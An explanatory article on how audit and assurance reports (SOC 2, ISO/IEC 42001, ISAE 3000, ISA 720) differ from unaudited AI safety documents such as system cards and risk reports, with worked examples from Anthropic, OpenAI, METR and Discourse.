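# Unaudited AI safety documents published alongside audited or reviewed reports

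## What an assurance report is and what AI companies publish beside it

AI companies publish two kinds of document about the safety of their work. In the first kind, an accountant or certification body signs a conclusion after comparing something the company does with a written standard. The second kind, which the company writes itself, consists of model cards, system cards and risk reports. These describe what an AI model can do, how staff tested it, what might go wrong and what the company has done about it, and they usually carry no auditor's conclusion. Both kinds appear on the same websites and sometimes on the same page, so readers have to work out which statements an outsider has vouched for.

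Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one example. On its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated on July 23, 2026, the company reports that it holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The same page describes Anthropic's system cards and links to a "Trust Center" for documents from the independent assessors who examine its cybersecurity. A support article listing Anthropic's credentials includes a SOC 2 report, an audit report in which a US accountant reports on a service organisation's controls over security and related matters. A customer can therefore collect an audit report about security controls, a certificate about management, and a system card. The system card is the only one of the three that describes how Claude behaves and the only one without a practitioner's conclusion.

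OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, by contrast, lists a SOC 2 examination and several ISO certificates under the heading "Our accreditations" and only links to material on model safety. The last badge in the list is marked as a self-assessment, so even a list of accreditations can include something the company filled in itself. Anyone can read OpenAI's system cards, which are unaudited, but the SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 is open only to authenticated users of its *Trust Portal*, so the general public learns little beyond the fact that it exists.

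### The parts of an assurance engagement

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a piece of information and gives a written conclusion, so that other people can have more confidence in that information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for this work. Its general standard for subjects other than historical financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013).

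Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result to make decisions. The responsible party is often also the client, who hires the practitioner. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the client or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user.

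Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98 percent of a set of requests for help with making a biological weapon. In the IAASB's terms, the model's behaviour is the underlying subject matter, and the 98 percent figure, which results from measuring that behaviour, is the subject matter information. The practitioner's conclusion would cover the figure. The criteria are the rules for measuring the behaviour. They specify which requests belong in the set, which version of the model is tested and what counts as a refusal. Evidence might include the test logs, a rerun of some of the tests and the company's records of how it chose the requests. The practitioner must judge whether there is enough evidence and whether it is good enough, and weigh evidence that contradicts the figure as well as evidence that supports it.

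The result of an assessment can depend on the criteria used. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. An AI model's refusal rate also depends on the scoring rule. If the model declines a request and then supplies half the answer, one rule will count a refusal and another a failure. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must therefore decide whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and whether the intended users will be able to see them. If these and the other preconditions are not met and the client will not fix them, the practitioner must decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires accepting it.

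### Reasonable and limited assurance

A practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance, and the wording of the conclusion shows which. A reasonable assurance conclusion is stated positively, as in one of the IAASB's model sentences: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." In a limited assurance conclusion, the practitioner writes that, based on the procedures performed, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has failed to comply in all material respects.

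A reader may infer from the positive form of the conclusion that the practitioner did enough work to reduce the risk of being wrong to an acceptably low level. Some risk remains because practitioners test samples, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. The phrase "in all material respects" also allows for errors too small to matter, although the practitioner must consider whether the uncorrected ones matter in total.

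The negative form supports much less. It means that the practitioner searched less thoroughly and found no sign of a serious error. In a limited engagement, the practitioner may rely mainly on questioning staff and comparing figures, examine fewer items, and test few controls or none. A practitioner who finds something suspicious must investigate until they can say whether the information is materially wrong, but they are less likely to find it in a lighter search. The IAASB requires the report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

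Limited assurance also covers a wide range. The work must at least be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, and it can provide anything up to just short of reasonable assurance. The report must summarise the work performed because, in the IAASB's view, the level of assurance ordinarily can't be quantified. Two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions may rest on very different amounts of checking, and readers can find this out only from the summary.

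A practitioner who is not satisfied modifies the conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the practitioner accepts the information "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse conclusion, the practitioner rejects it, and in a disclaimer, the practitioner declines to conclude for lack of evidence. If a company says only that it "has undergone" an examination, readers can't tell which of these it received.

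Neither level of assurance means the practitioner has found the model safe. In the invented example, the practitioner would be giving assurance only that the company reported its refusal rate correctly. A correctly reported rate of 60 percent would have received the same clean conclusion.

### Audits, reviews, certificates and evaluations

People use "audit" for almost any outside check, which causes confusion in AI. In accounting, "audit" strictly means an examination of historical financial statements that provides reasonable assurance. A review provides limited assurance on the same kind of statements, mostly through enquiries and analysis.

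Attestation is the most important form of assurance outside financial statements. Someone other than the practitioner, commonly the company itself, does the measuring, and the practitioner gives a conclusion on the result. If the practitioner also does the measuring, the IAASB calls it a direct engagement. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report.

Certification comes from a separate tradition. An accredited body inspects an organisation's management system (its policies, roles and procedures) and certifies that it meets the requirements of a standard. Anthropic (2025) announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. It said it hoped the certificate would give "further assurance" of its commitment to AI safety, using "assurance" in the everyday sense. The certificate concerns how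 Anthropic manages its AI work, which can be orderly even when a test gives an unwelcome result.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out checks agreed with the client in advance and reports the result of each. The practitioner gives no conclusion, so readers must draw their own. The IAASB does not count this work, or consulting, as assurance.

Outside evaluation is the loosest category and, for AI models, the closest to what worries people. A government institute or research organisation tests a model, or reads the developer's account of it, and reports its findings. In its reply to the OECD's reporting framework for AI developers, OpenAI gave two examples from its o1 model. Apollo Research tested the model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its users did not set, and METR tested how well it could work by itself and carry out AI research. OpenAI added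 that it reports such findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". The public may therefore read about an outside test in a document that the developer wrote and edited.

How far a third-party assessment of AI falls short of assurance depends on the assessor's access and on who sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers give more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can strongly influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner decides which procedures to perform and must refuse a job if the client's restrictions seem likely to make a conclusion impossible. An outside evaluator may know more than any accountant about what a model can do and still have no such rule to rely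 on.

Brundage and colleagues want "audit" to mean something stronger, the verification of a developer's safety claims and practices by independent experts with deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out material deception by the company. These levels are unrelated to reasonable and limited assurance, so a "level 1" audit of a model is not equivalent to an accountant's opinion.

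### The safety documents

The model card is the oldest of the safety documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, covering the model's details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight later documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and traced how the idea developed. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 helped establish the system card, a longer document that also covers the safeguards around the model and the case for releasing it. Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models is 124 pages long.

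Companies write their own system cards and publish them at or near a model's release. Anthropic issues a card or an addendum with each new model family. Each includes benchmark results, known limitations, some information on training, and the outcomes of safety tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find its faults.

In a safety framework, a company commits in advance to thresholds, such as a given degree of help towards a chemical or biological weapon, and to the protections it will put in place if a model reaches them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and updated it in February 2026. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Meta an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Since December 2025, Anthropic has also had a Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting legal requirements, including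 California's SB 53. It describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, as voluntary.

A risk report ties the other documents together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. It contains the company's overall judgement of the risk from its systems and its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying them. The report goes to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect directors. Anthropic says the report is subject to review by independent outside parties.

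A document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro is a short summary, and the argument that the model was fit to release is in a separate framework report. Meta put everything for its Muse Spark model into one "Safety & Preparedness Report", including its estimate of the danger before and after safeguards.

By 2026 the larger of these documents had become arguments for a decision. Samadi notes that companies rarely call them safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), but readers encounter them as such because each has to support the claim that the company did enough testing and put enough protections in place to release the system. Samadi finds that much of the chain from test to conclusion stays inside the company. This is one reader's assessment of eight documents, and Samadi did not check whether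 their claims were true. Still, the description fits the vocabulary of assurance fairly well. The framework's thresholds serve as the criteria and the system card provides the subject matter information, but the developer has written both and nobody acts as the practitioner.

### What "unaudited" means

A safety document is unaudited if no practitioner has given a conclusion on it under an assurance standard. This does not make its contents false or even doubtful. Some of the most informative passages in these documents run against the company's commercial interest, which suggests that the companies were not writing only to reassure. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 card that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle, and in the o1 card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk. Anthropic stated that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold concerning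 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections.

An unaudited document may also have had many outside readers. Institutes and research groups test models before release, and external reviewers comment on risk reports. If the document accompanied audited information, an auditor may have had a duty to read it, but this reading provides no assurance. Audited information can also be wrong, because reasonable assurance is less than certainty.

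When a document is unaudited, nobody has both the access and the professional obligation to look for what the company left out. The IAASB counts an omission as a misstatement, so a practitioner providing assurance has to consider whether the missing material would change a reader's understanding. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders with access to the model can rerun some published tests and dispute the scores, but they can't do this for tests the company never disclosed.

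## Finding where the assurance stops

A reader can find the limits of an assurance report by looking up eight facts, most of which are in the practitioner's signed letter at the front. It helps to check them in order, because a reader who finds that the report covers the wrong product doesn't need to study its criteria. SOC 2 reports are the most useful examples because Anthropic and OpenAI both have one and a few smaller organisations have put theirs online in full.

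1. Start with the exact document and version, which are on the cover. Companies leave old notices online: on its Trust Portal, OpenAI still calls a report for January to June 2025 its "most recent", just above the notice for the report that replaced it. If a company mentions only "our SOC 2", ask for the type and the dates.

2. The legal entity and the system are in the letter's first sentence, under "Scope". The legal name can be unfamiliar. Discourse, which makes forum software, appears in its report as Civilized Discourse Construction Kit, Inc., and the auditor examined only its hosted service. A product outside the named system is outside the report, even if the same company sells it.

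3. The same sentence gives a single date ("as of") or a period ("throughout the period"). The auditor signs later, and the signature doesn't extend the coverage. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)*, from a translation software company, covers August to October 2024, and the auditor signed it in May 2025. For the six months in between, readers have only the company's word.

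4. The criteria for a SOC 2 report come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company picks the categories and the letter names them. If one is missing, nobody examined the system against it, which is different from the system having failed.

5. The level of assurance is in the passage on the auditor's responsibilities, and any qualification is in the opinion. "Reasonable assurance" has two meanings in these letters. The auditor obtains it about the controls, and the controls in turn give the company reasonable assurance of keeping its security commitments. A clean opinion therefore leaves room for a breach. A document with no named standard and no opinion is probably not an assurance report.

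6. Check what the letter includes by cross-reference. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor points to the company's description in Section 3 and to any tests in Section 4, which brings both inside the boundary. A reference in the other direction has no such effect, so a system card that links to a SOC 2 report is still unaudited. So is the safety research that OpenAI announces in the same list as its audit reports.

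7. Anything carved out is usually in the letter's second paragraph. Most software companies rent their servers, and the auditor commonly leaves the hosting company's controls out and assumes that they work. A reader who depends on those controls needs the hosting company's own report.

8. The permitted users are under "Restricted Use", just before the signature. Schellman & Company, Discourse's auditor, adds inside the cover that anyone else reads the report at their own risk and acquires no rights against the firm. Discourse has the report on its website all the same, so a public document may not be one that the public is entitled to rely on.

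### The parts of a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report usually has four or five numbered sections. Section 1 is the auditor's letter. In Section 2, management asserts almost exactly what the auditor concludes in Section 1. In Section 3, the company describes the system's infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures. The auditor gives an opinion on whether this description meets the AICPA's criteria for system descriptions. Section 4 lists the criteria for security, or for whichever categories apply, and the controls the company uses to meet each criterion.

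The rest of Section 4 depends on the type of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and the section can list them without any tests. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and Section 4 describes how the auditor tested each control and the result.

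Discourse's Type 2 report, for June 2025 to May 2026, illustrates the difference between auditing a control's design and auditing its operation. One control requires staff to review every quarter who has access to the company's systems. An auditor looking only at the design would have little reason to object. Schellman, the auditor, asked for the completed reviews and found that staff had skipped two of the four. They had also skipped two of the four reviews of who could physically enter the data centres. Schellman still gave a clean opinion because it judged that the controls operated effectively "in all material respects". Someone who reads only the opinion letter will learn that there were exceptions but not what they were.

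Some tests are also much stronger than others. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide for companies that receive SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, advises caution if the auditor relied mostly on asking staff. It also criticises the "test of one", in which the auditor checks a single item as evidence for a whole period. One security alert proves that the monitoring tool produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with them all year.

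Discourse's report includes both weaker and stronger tests. For security monitoring, Schellman inspected the settings, one example alert and one repair ticket. For vulnerabilities rated high risk, it inspected the paperwork for a sample of findings from the period. The report gives the same result for both, "No exceptions noted", although the second test is better evidence about the year as a whole.

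Auditors can't test a control that never had to operate. OneMeta had no security incident in the three months its report covers, so its auditor, Insight Assurance, could not test how staff respond to one. Insight Assurance explained this in a separate paragraph of its letter and still gave a clean opinion. A reader who cares most about incident response would learn almost nothing about it from the report, even though it is a Type 2 report.

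### The section the auditor's report does not cover

The optional last section contains information from management that the auditor's opinion does not cover. In the AICPA's layout it is Section 5, "Other Information Provided That Is Not Covered by the Service Auditor's Report". The number can vary, so it is safer to look for the heading. Stavrakas (2021) writes in *What is Section 5 of the SOC 2?* that her audit firm, Linford & Co., puts this information in Section 6. The auditor should also disclaim the section in their letter. In Discourse's report, for example, Schellman writes "we express no opinion on it" about management's responses.

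Companies most often use the section to respond to exceptions, the auditor's term for failed tests of a control. According to Stavrakas, they also use it to announce plans for new systems, describe services the audit didn't cover, and report new leadership, restructuring or an acquisition. Some of this is close to advertising, since, as she notes, describing other services can tell customers about products they didn't know existed. The auditor reads the section before issuing the report but does not ask for evidence to support it.

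Stavrakas gives an invented example in which a company has a control requiring its workstations to be encrypted. The auditor inspects ten, finds one unencrypted, and reports this in Section 4. In Section 5 the company replies that a monitoring tool had failed, that it encrypted the machine at once, and that its user had no access to client data. The company adds that it has since inspected every workstation and found encryption switched on.

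She offers this as a model response, and it covers what a customer would want to know, but the auditor established only that one of the ten machines checked was unencrypted. If the ten were a random sample from a large fleet, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from under 1 percent to about 44 percent. The claims that every workstation now has encryption and that no client data was at risk come from the company alone, and a customer may care more about the second.

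Discourse's last section is a real example of this. A table there reprints the auditor's findings about the missed access reviews, with management's response in the bottom row. Management writes that it has set up automated alerts to remind staff and to escalate incomplete reviews before their deadlines. This may well be true, and the fix is sensible, but Schellman did not test the alerts, and nobody can know whether they prevent missed reviews until several quarters have passed.

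A company can turn a remediation promise into tested information by bringing the new control into the audit. Stavrakas explains that the auditor then tests the control in Section 4, even if it operated for only part of the period, and management's response can refer to that test. Readers can look for a test of a promise like Discourse's in Section 4 of the following year's report.

### METR's Type 1 report

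METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o1 model, measures whether AI systems have dangerous abilities to act on their own. AI developers give METR access to unreleased models, so they want to know that it can keep those models secure. The public is more likely to want to know whether its evaluations are right. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* helps answer the developers' question but not the public's.

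The report covers one system at Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc. (METR), the Production Inspect Action Platform, on which METR runs its evaluations. Security is the only category covered. Insight Assurance signed the letter on December 16, 2025, but its opinion is about August 1, 2025. The title and the opinion make clear that this is a Type 1 report about a single day. One line in Section 4 reads "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which looks like a leftover from a Type 2 template.

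The auditor did not examine Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform. METR therefore lists no control of its own under the criterion for physical access to data centres and assigns the whole matter to AWS. METR also puts developer sandboxes and non-production accounts out of scope. The report has no unaudited final section. Its use is restricted to METR, its partners and similar parties with enough knowledge to understand it.

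In its opinion, Insight Assurance concludes that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if AWS met its own responsibilities. For example, METR writes that it removes a departing employee's access within three days. The opinion supports the view that this rule is reasonable, but provides no evidence that anyone at METR followed it in July or September.

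Section 3 includes the claim that METR's platform delivers "comprehensive model capability assessments". The auditor compared the description with rules for describing a system, and the controls with criteria for security. Nobody examined whether METR's tasks measure what they should, or whether a model might have done better with different tools, so the auditor did not endorse the claim, although a hurried reader could think so. METR did not choose the processing integrity category, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category would have come closer to addressing these questions, but it would not have settled whether METR had picked the right test.

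METR's own account of its security is more detailed than the SOC 2 report, but the auditor's opinion doesn't cover it. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes codenames for unreleased models, mock questioning of new staff, and a login system that accepts only FIDO2, a standard that resists phishing. The controls in the SOC 2 report are looser and allow passwords, multi-factor authentication or cryptographic keys. METR may have tightened its rules after August 2025, or it may have described them loosely for the auditor.

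Two later incidents are relevant to how to read the report. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models from a researcher's personal cloud server, which a fault had left open to the internet. They used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have let outsiders reach unpublished data, including some from sensitive models. METR believes attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

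Neither incident shows that the auditor was wrong. Both came long after August 1, 2025, and the first began on a personal server rather than on the platform that the auditor examined. It is less clear whether the second involved that platform. METR's system includes a "web viewer", but METR says in the report that its web pages can be reached only through a private network, so the public viewer in the incident was probably separate or newer. A partner who wanted evidence about spring 2026 would have needed a Type 2 report covering those months.

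### OpenAI's SOC 2 report and Anthropic's certificate

A reader can answer about half of the eight questions from OpenAI's public pages. The current report is a Type 2 report for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and OpenAI states that it covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity is again missing. The previous report's period ended on June 30, 2025, so the two reports cover eighteen months without a gap. A customer has to log in and read the report itself to see the wording of the opinion, the exceptions and the carve-outs.

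OpenAI lists the systems in scope separately, in *Product compliance status* (2026). The list, updated on July 28, names eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex. It doesn't include ChatGPT's consumer plans or any models. When customers use a model through the API Platform, an auditor has examined the controls of the system it runs on, but not how the model answers.

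Some developers offer a SOC 3 report to people who can't get the full SOC 2 report. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, describes its SOC 3 report as a public summary of the same audit. Readers can use a summary like this to check the entity, period and opinion. It has the same scope as the full report but generally omits the tests of each control, which would help readers judge how thorough the audit was.

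An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no opinion or tests, but readers still need to check its entity, date and scope. The certificate should include a scope statement. Scope varies by company. AWS announced a certificate in 2024 that covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe. It is not evidence about AWS's other AI services, which may be just as well run. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* lists the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.

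Anthropic's public statements are less specific. In its January 2025 announcement, Anthropic writes that the certificate covers "our AI management system" and names no products or models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) adds the legal entity and a date, October 21, 2025, but doesn't give the scope. A reader has to open the certificate in Anthropic's Trust Center to learn whether the management system extends to training new models or only to selling access to finished ones. Anyone can easily check the certificate's validity in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which is searchable by company name, certificate number or standard.

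Salesforce explains that these certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A certificate from 2025 may therefore still be in good standing in 2026, whereas a SOC 2 report does not cover anything after its period ends. The certification body keeps checking the management system, but it does not return to approve each model.

### Which system-card claims fall inside the scope

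A SOC 2 report covers the controls around a service, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation that runs it. Most claims in a system card, including test results, known limitations and details of training, are about the model, so neither document covers them.

The overlap is in statements about protection and process, which many safety documents also contain. For example, Anthropic writes in the August 2025 edition of its Transparency Hub that two-party controls prevent one person acting alone from accessing its models. An auditor could test that claim, but did so only if the control appears in Section 4 and the system in Section 3 includes the place where Anthropic stores the models. A report on a customer-facing service might not cover that storage.

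| Claim in a safety document | SOC 2 report on security | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to the model | Inside, if the report lists this control for the right system | Outside as a specific fact |
| The company encrypts customers' conversations | Inside, if the product is in scope | Outside as a specific fact |
| The company assesses risks before releasing a model | Outside, unless the risk is to the security of the service | Inside as a process, if the scope includes model development |
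| The model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests | Outside | Outside |
| The model is below the company's threshold for biological weapons | Outside | Outside |

The third row is the easiest to misread. A certificate can support the claim that a company has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but it does not cover what the company finds when it applies that procedure to a particular model, such as "the risk is low".

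### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to cite a certificate as proof that a model is safe. Companies rarely claim this outright, but they mention certificates close to discussions of model safety. Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its methods for assessing "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks", along with red teaming and outside evaluations by government institutes. It describes the certificate as independent validation of its "risk frameworks", which is roughly what a management-system certificate can support. A reader skimming the list could still conclude that the certification body had tested Claude for the same dangers as the government institutes had.

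The word "certification" adds to the confusion because it suggests a pass mark and a lasting status. METR refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification", but a Type I report has neither. It is an accountant's opinion on the design of some controls on a single day.

People also cite a report that is older than the model. OpenAI's current SOC 2 report covers a period ending June 30, 2026, so it can't contain evidence about how the company handled a model it released in July. The controls may well have continued unchanged, and that is a fair working assumption for a question about encryption. The assumption is much weaker if the new model came with new tools, new access to customers' files or a new hosting arrangement.

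Product names cause the last kind of error. The notice for OpenAI's 2025 report lists ChatGPT Team and ChatGPT Edu, while the company's 2026 list has ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT for Education. These are probably the same products under new names, but a buyer should get that confirmed in writing. "Claude" is harder to interpret because it can mean a family of models, a consumer app or a business service. Anthropic limits its article on certifications to commercial products and sends users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to a different page. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a companion document to a Texas state certification, gives the service's name as "Anthropic: Claude", but the description underneath covers only Claude for Enterprise.

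## What auditors do with accompanying information they have not audited

An auditor who signs an opinion on a company's accounts must also read much of what the company publishes with them. The accounts usually appear in an annual report, alongside a chairman's statement, a discussion of risks and perhaps some pages on AI safety. The main rules for this other information are in the IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015), which applies to audits of financial statements.

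Auditors read the rest of the annual report to protect the audit. If it conflicts with the accounts, the accounts may be wrong. If the rest of the report is wrong instead, readers may lose trust in the accounts and the opinion, or make bad decisions. Auditors do not need more evidence than their opinion on the accounts requires, and the IAASB states that the work is not an assurance engagement on the other information.

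### How the auditor reads an annual report

The auditor first asks management which documents make up the annual report and when the company will issue them. An annual report informs owners about the company's operations and finances. It can be one volume or several documents that together serve that purpose, such as a management report and a separate statement on governance. Law or custom often determines what it includes. If the company is still considering a voluntary report and can't confirm its purpose or timing, the auditor does not have to treat it as part of the annual report.

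Next, the auditor obtains the final versions, if possible before signing the audit opinion. If a document is late, the auditor still signs, but asks management to confirm in writing that it will provide the final version before the company issues it. The auditor reads that version when it arrives.

The auditor has the most to do when reading figures that repeat, summarise or expand on figures in the accounts. The auditor must compare a selection of these with the accounts, chosen for their importance to readers, size and sensitivity. Directors' share awards, for example, are sensitive even when small. If two figures differ because the company calculated them differently, the auditor can ask for a reconciliation, a schedule of the steps from one number to the other, and check its items and arithmetic.

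Other passages concern things the auditor learned during the audit that the accounts may not show, such as where the company operates, which products it launched or how its internal controls work. The auditor considers whether these passages are consistent with what they learned. They may be able to do this from memory, particularly if they are experienced, read the board minutes and met management. An auditor who can't recall the details of a lawsuit may need to look them up in the audit files, but does not have to run new tests.

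Some of the text is unrelated to the accounts or the audit. The IAASB gives greenhouse gas emissions as an example. For such text, the auditor only has to stay alert for signs of a material misstatement, such as a claim that conflicts with the auditor's general knowledge or two passages that contradict each other. Most statements about how an AI model behaves belong in this group, because a financial auditor has little reason to learn how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

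Omissions count as misstatements here, as they do in assured information. If the annual report discusses the performance measures that management uses but leaves one out, the report may be misleading. A company that listed its safety tests but left out the one that went badly could similarly be at fault. This rule applies only to matters the company has chosen to discuss, so a company that writes nothing about safety has not misstated anything under it.

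The auditor also judges what is material by the needs of the people who use the accounts, mainly to make economic decisions. An error in a safety figure could matter a great deal to the public and still be too small to influence an investor. If a company's main product is an AI model, errors that matter to the public will often matter to investors too, but the auditor is not required to consider what the public needs to know.

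### When something looks wrong

The auditor first raises the matter with management and may ask for evidence to support the statement. This probably resolves many apparent conflicts, since management may have reasonable grounds for a different judgement. If the explanation is not enough, the auditor does further work to find out whether the other information is wrong, the accounts are wrong, or the auditor has misunderstood the company.

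The auditor handles an error in the accounts under the ordinary audit rules. If the other information is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it and checks that the correction is made. If management refuses, the auditor takes the request to those who oversee the company, usually the board.

If the board also refuses to correct the misstatement and the auditor has not yet signed the audit report, the auditor's main options are to describe the misstatement in the report or to withdraw from the audit where the law allows. A refusal can also undermine the audit, because auditors rely on many statements from management and may not be able to trust managers who insist on publishing something false. In rare cases the auditor may decline to give any opinion on the accounts.

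An auditor who finds the error after signing must try to alert the people who rely on the audit report. Depending on the law, this could mean issuing an amended report, speaking at a shareholders' meeting or contacting a regulator.

The procedure is weakest for subjects that the auditor doesn't understand. The IAASB accepts that the auditor may not be able to assess management's answers fully, and suggests asking management to consult a qualified third party. If doubt remains, the auditor may take legal advice, consider what the doubt means for the audit report, or withdraw. Few auditors seem likely to withdraw over one safety figure that they could neither confirm nor disprove.

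### What "nothing to report" means

The audit report must have a section on other information if the auditor has obtained any of it by the date of signing or, for a listed company, expects to receive it later. In this section the auditor names the documents, explains that management is responsible for them and that the opinion does not cover them, and describes the duty to read them. The auditor then either describes any uncorrected material misstatement or uses the standard sentence "We have nothing to report in this regard."

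This sentence means that the auditor read the documents obtained before signing and did not conclude that they contained an uncorrected material misstatement. It is not evidence that the auditor checked each fact, compared every figure or understood every subject. It also doesn't mean that the first draft was accurate, because the sentence would be the same if management had corrected several errors at the auditor's request.

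The auditor may also have doubts that don't appear in the sentence. Auditors have to report a misstatement only if they conclude that one exists. An auditor who doubted a safety claim, asked about it and couldn't reach a conclusion would have to consider whether to mention this, but the IAASB prescribes no wording for doing so.

Readers should check which documents the section lists, because the sentence doesn't cover any that arrived later. A missing section is harder to interpret, because it may have either of two causes. An unlisted company may not have finished its annual report when the auditor signed, or the auditor may have disclaimed an opinion on the accounts. After a disclaimer, the auditor leaves the section out so that it does not distract from the disclaimer.

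### Similar duties in other engagements

A developer's assurance reports may fall under other standards, depending on their subject. The general rule is in paragraph 62 of ISAE 3000. Sustainability reports will have their own standard, the IAASB's ISSA 5000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces in *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2710*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates them. For SOC 2 reports, the rule is in AT-C section 205 of the AICPA's attestation standards.

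| Standard | Documents covered | Work required | Must the report mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000, paragraph 62 | A document that contains the assured information and the assurance report | Read for material inconsistencies with either one. Discuss these, and any material misstatement of fact, and take further action as appropriate | No, but the practitioner may describe an inconsistency there |
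| ISSA 5000, paragraphs 171–177 and 202 | The document or documents that will contain the assured sustainability information and the assurance report | Read for conflicts with the assured information or the practitioner's knowledge. Stay alert to other apparent misstatements and seek corrections | Yes, if the practitioner has the material by the report date and does not disclaim a conclusion |
| PCAOB AS 2710 | Annual reports to investors, annual reports filed under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, charities' public annual reports, and other documents the auditor looks at on request | Read for material inconsistencies with the accounts. No duty to corroborate | No, but the auditor may add a paragraph about an uncorrected inconsistency |
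| AICPA AT-C section 205 | A document that contains the practitioner's report, the examined information and other information | Read for material inconsistencies, discuss them and take further action as appropriate | Not under the general rule, though SOC 2 auditors normally disclaim the extra section |

Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner compares the other information with the assured information and the assurance report. Unlike ISA 720, the standard does not require a separate comparison with everything the practitioner learned on the job. A practitioner who notices an unrelated factual error must still raise it, and may respond by withholding the assurance report. If an AI developer hired a practitioner to give assurance on its model's refusal rate and printed the assurance report inside the system card, the practitioner would have to read the rest of the card.

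ISSA 5000 is closer to ISA 720. ISSA 5000 applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 (the 2027 financial year for companies that use the calendar year), although practitioners may adopt it sooner. If a company publishes its accounts together with its sustainability information, the audited accounts count as other information for the sustainability practitioner, who must normally tell the financial auditor about any apparent error in them. A chapter on AI safety in the same document would also be other information if it lay outside the part under assurance.

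The PCAOB says that an auditor who believes a statement unrelated to the audited information is false should consider that they may lack the expertise to assess it, that there may be no standards for judging its presentation, and that there may be valid differences of opinion. All three apply to many claims about AI safety. A PCAOB footnote adds that "mere reading" is an inadequate basis for an opinion. An auditor can give an opinion on supplementary information under separate rules, but that requires further work.

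Under the AICPA's rule, Schellman had to read the promise of automated reminders in the last section of Discourse's SOC 2 report, but did not have to test the promise.

### Why auditors don't usually read system cards

An auditor has to read a safety statement, such as a system card, if it is in a company's annual report, but normally has no duty to read the same statement if the company publishes it separately. The IAASB lists product responsibility, sustainability and human rights reports among those that are not typically part of an annual report when issued separately. A system card is much like a product responsibility report, since it describes a product's risks and what the maker has done about them.

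Reports that a company prepares for a specific regulatory purpose are typically not part of its annual report, even if they must be public. A safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with California's SB 53 would therefore probably not be part of the developer's annual report.

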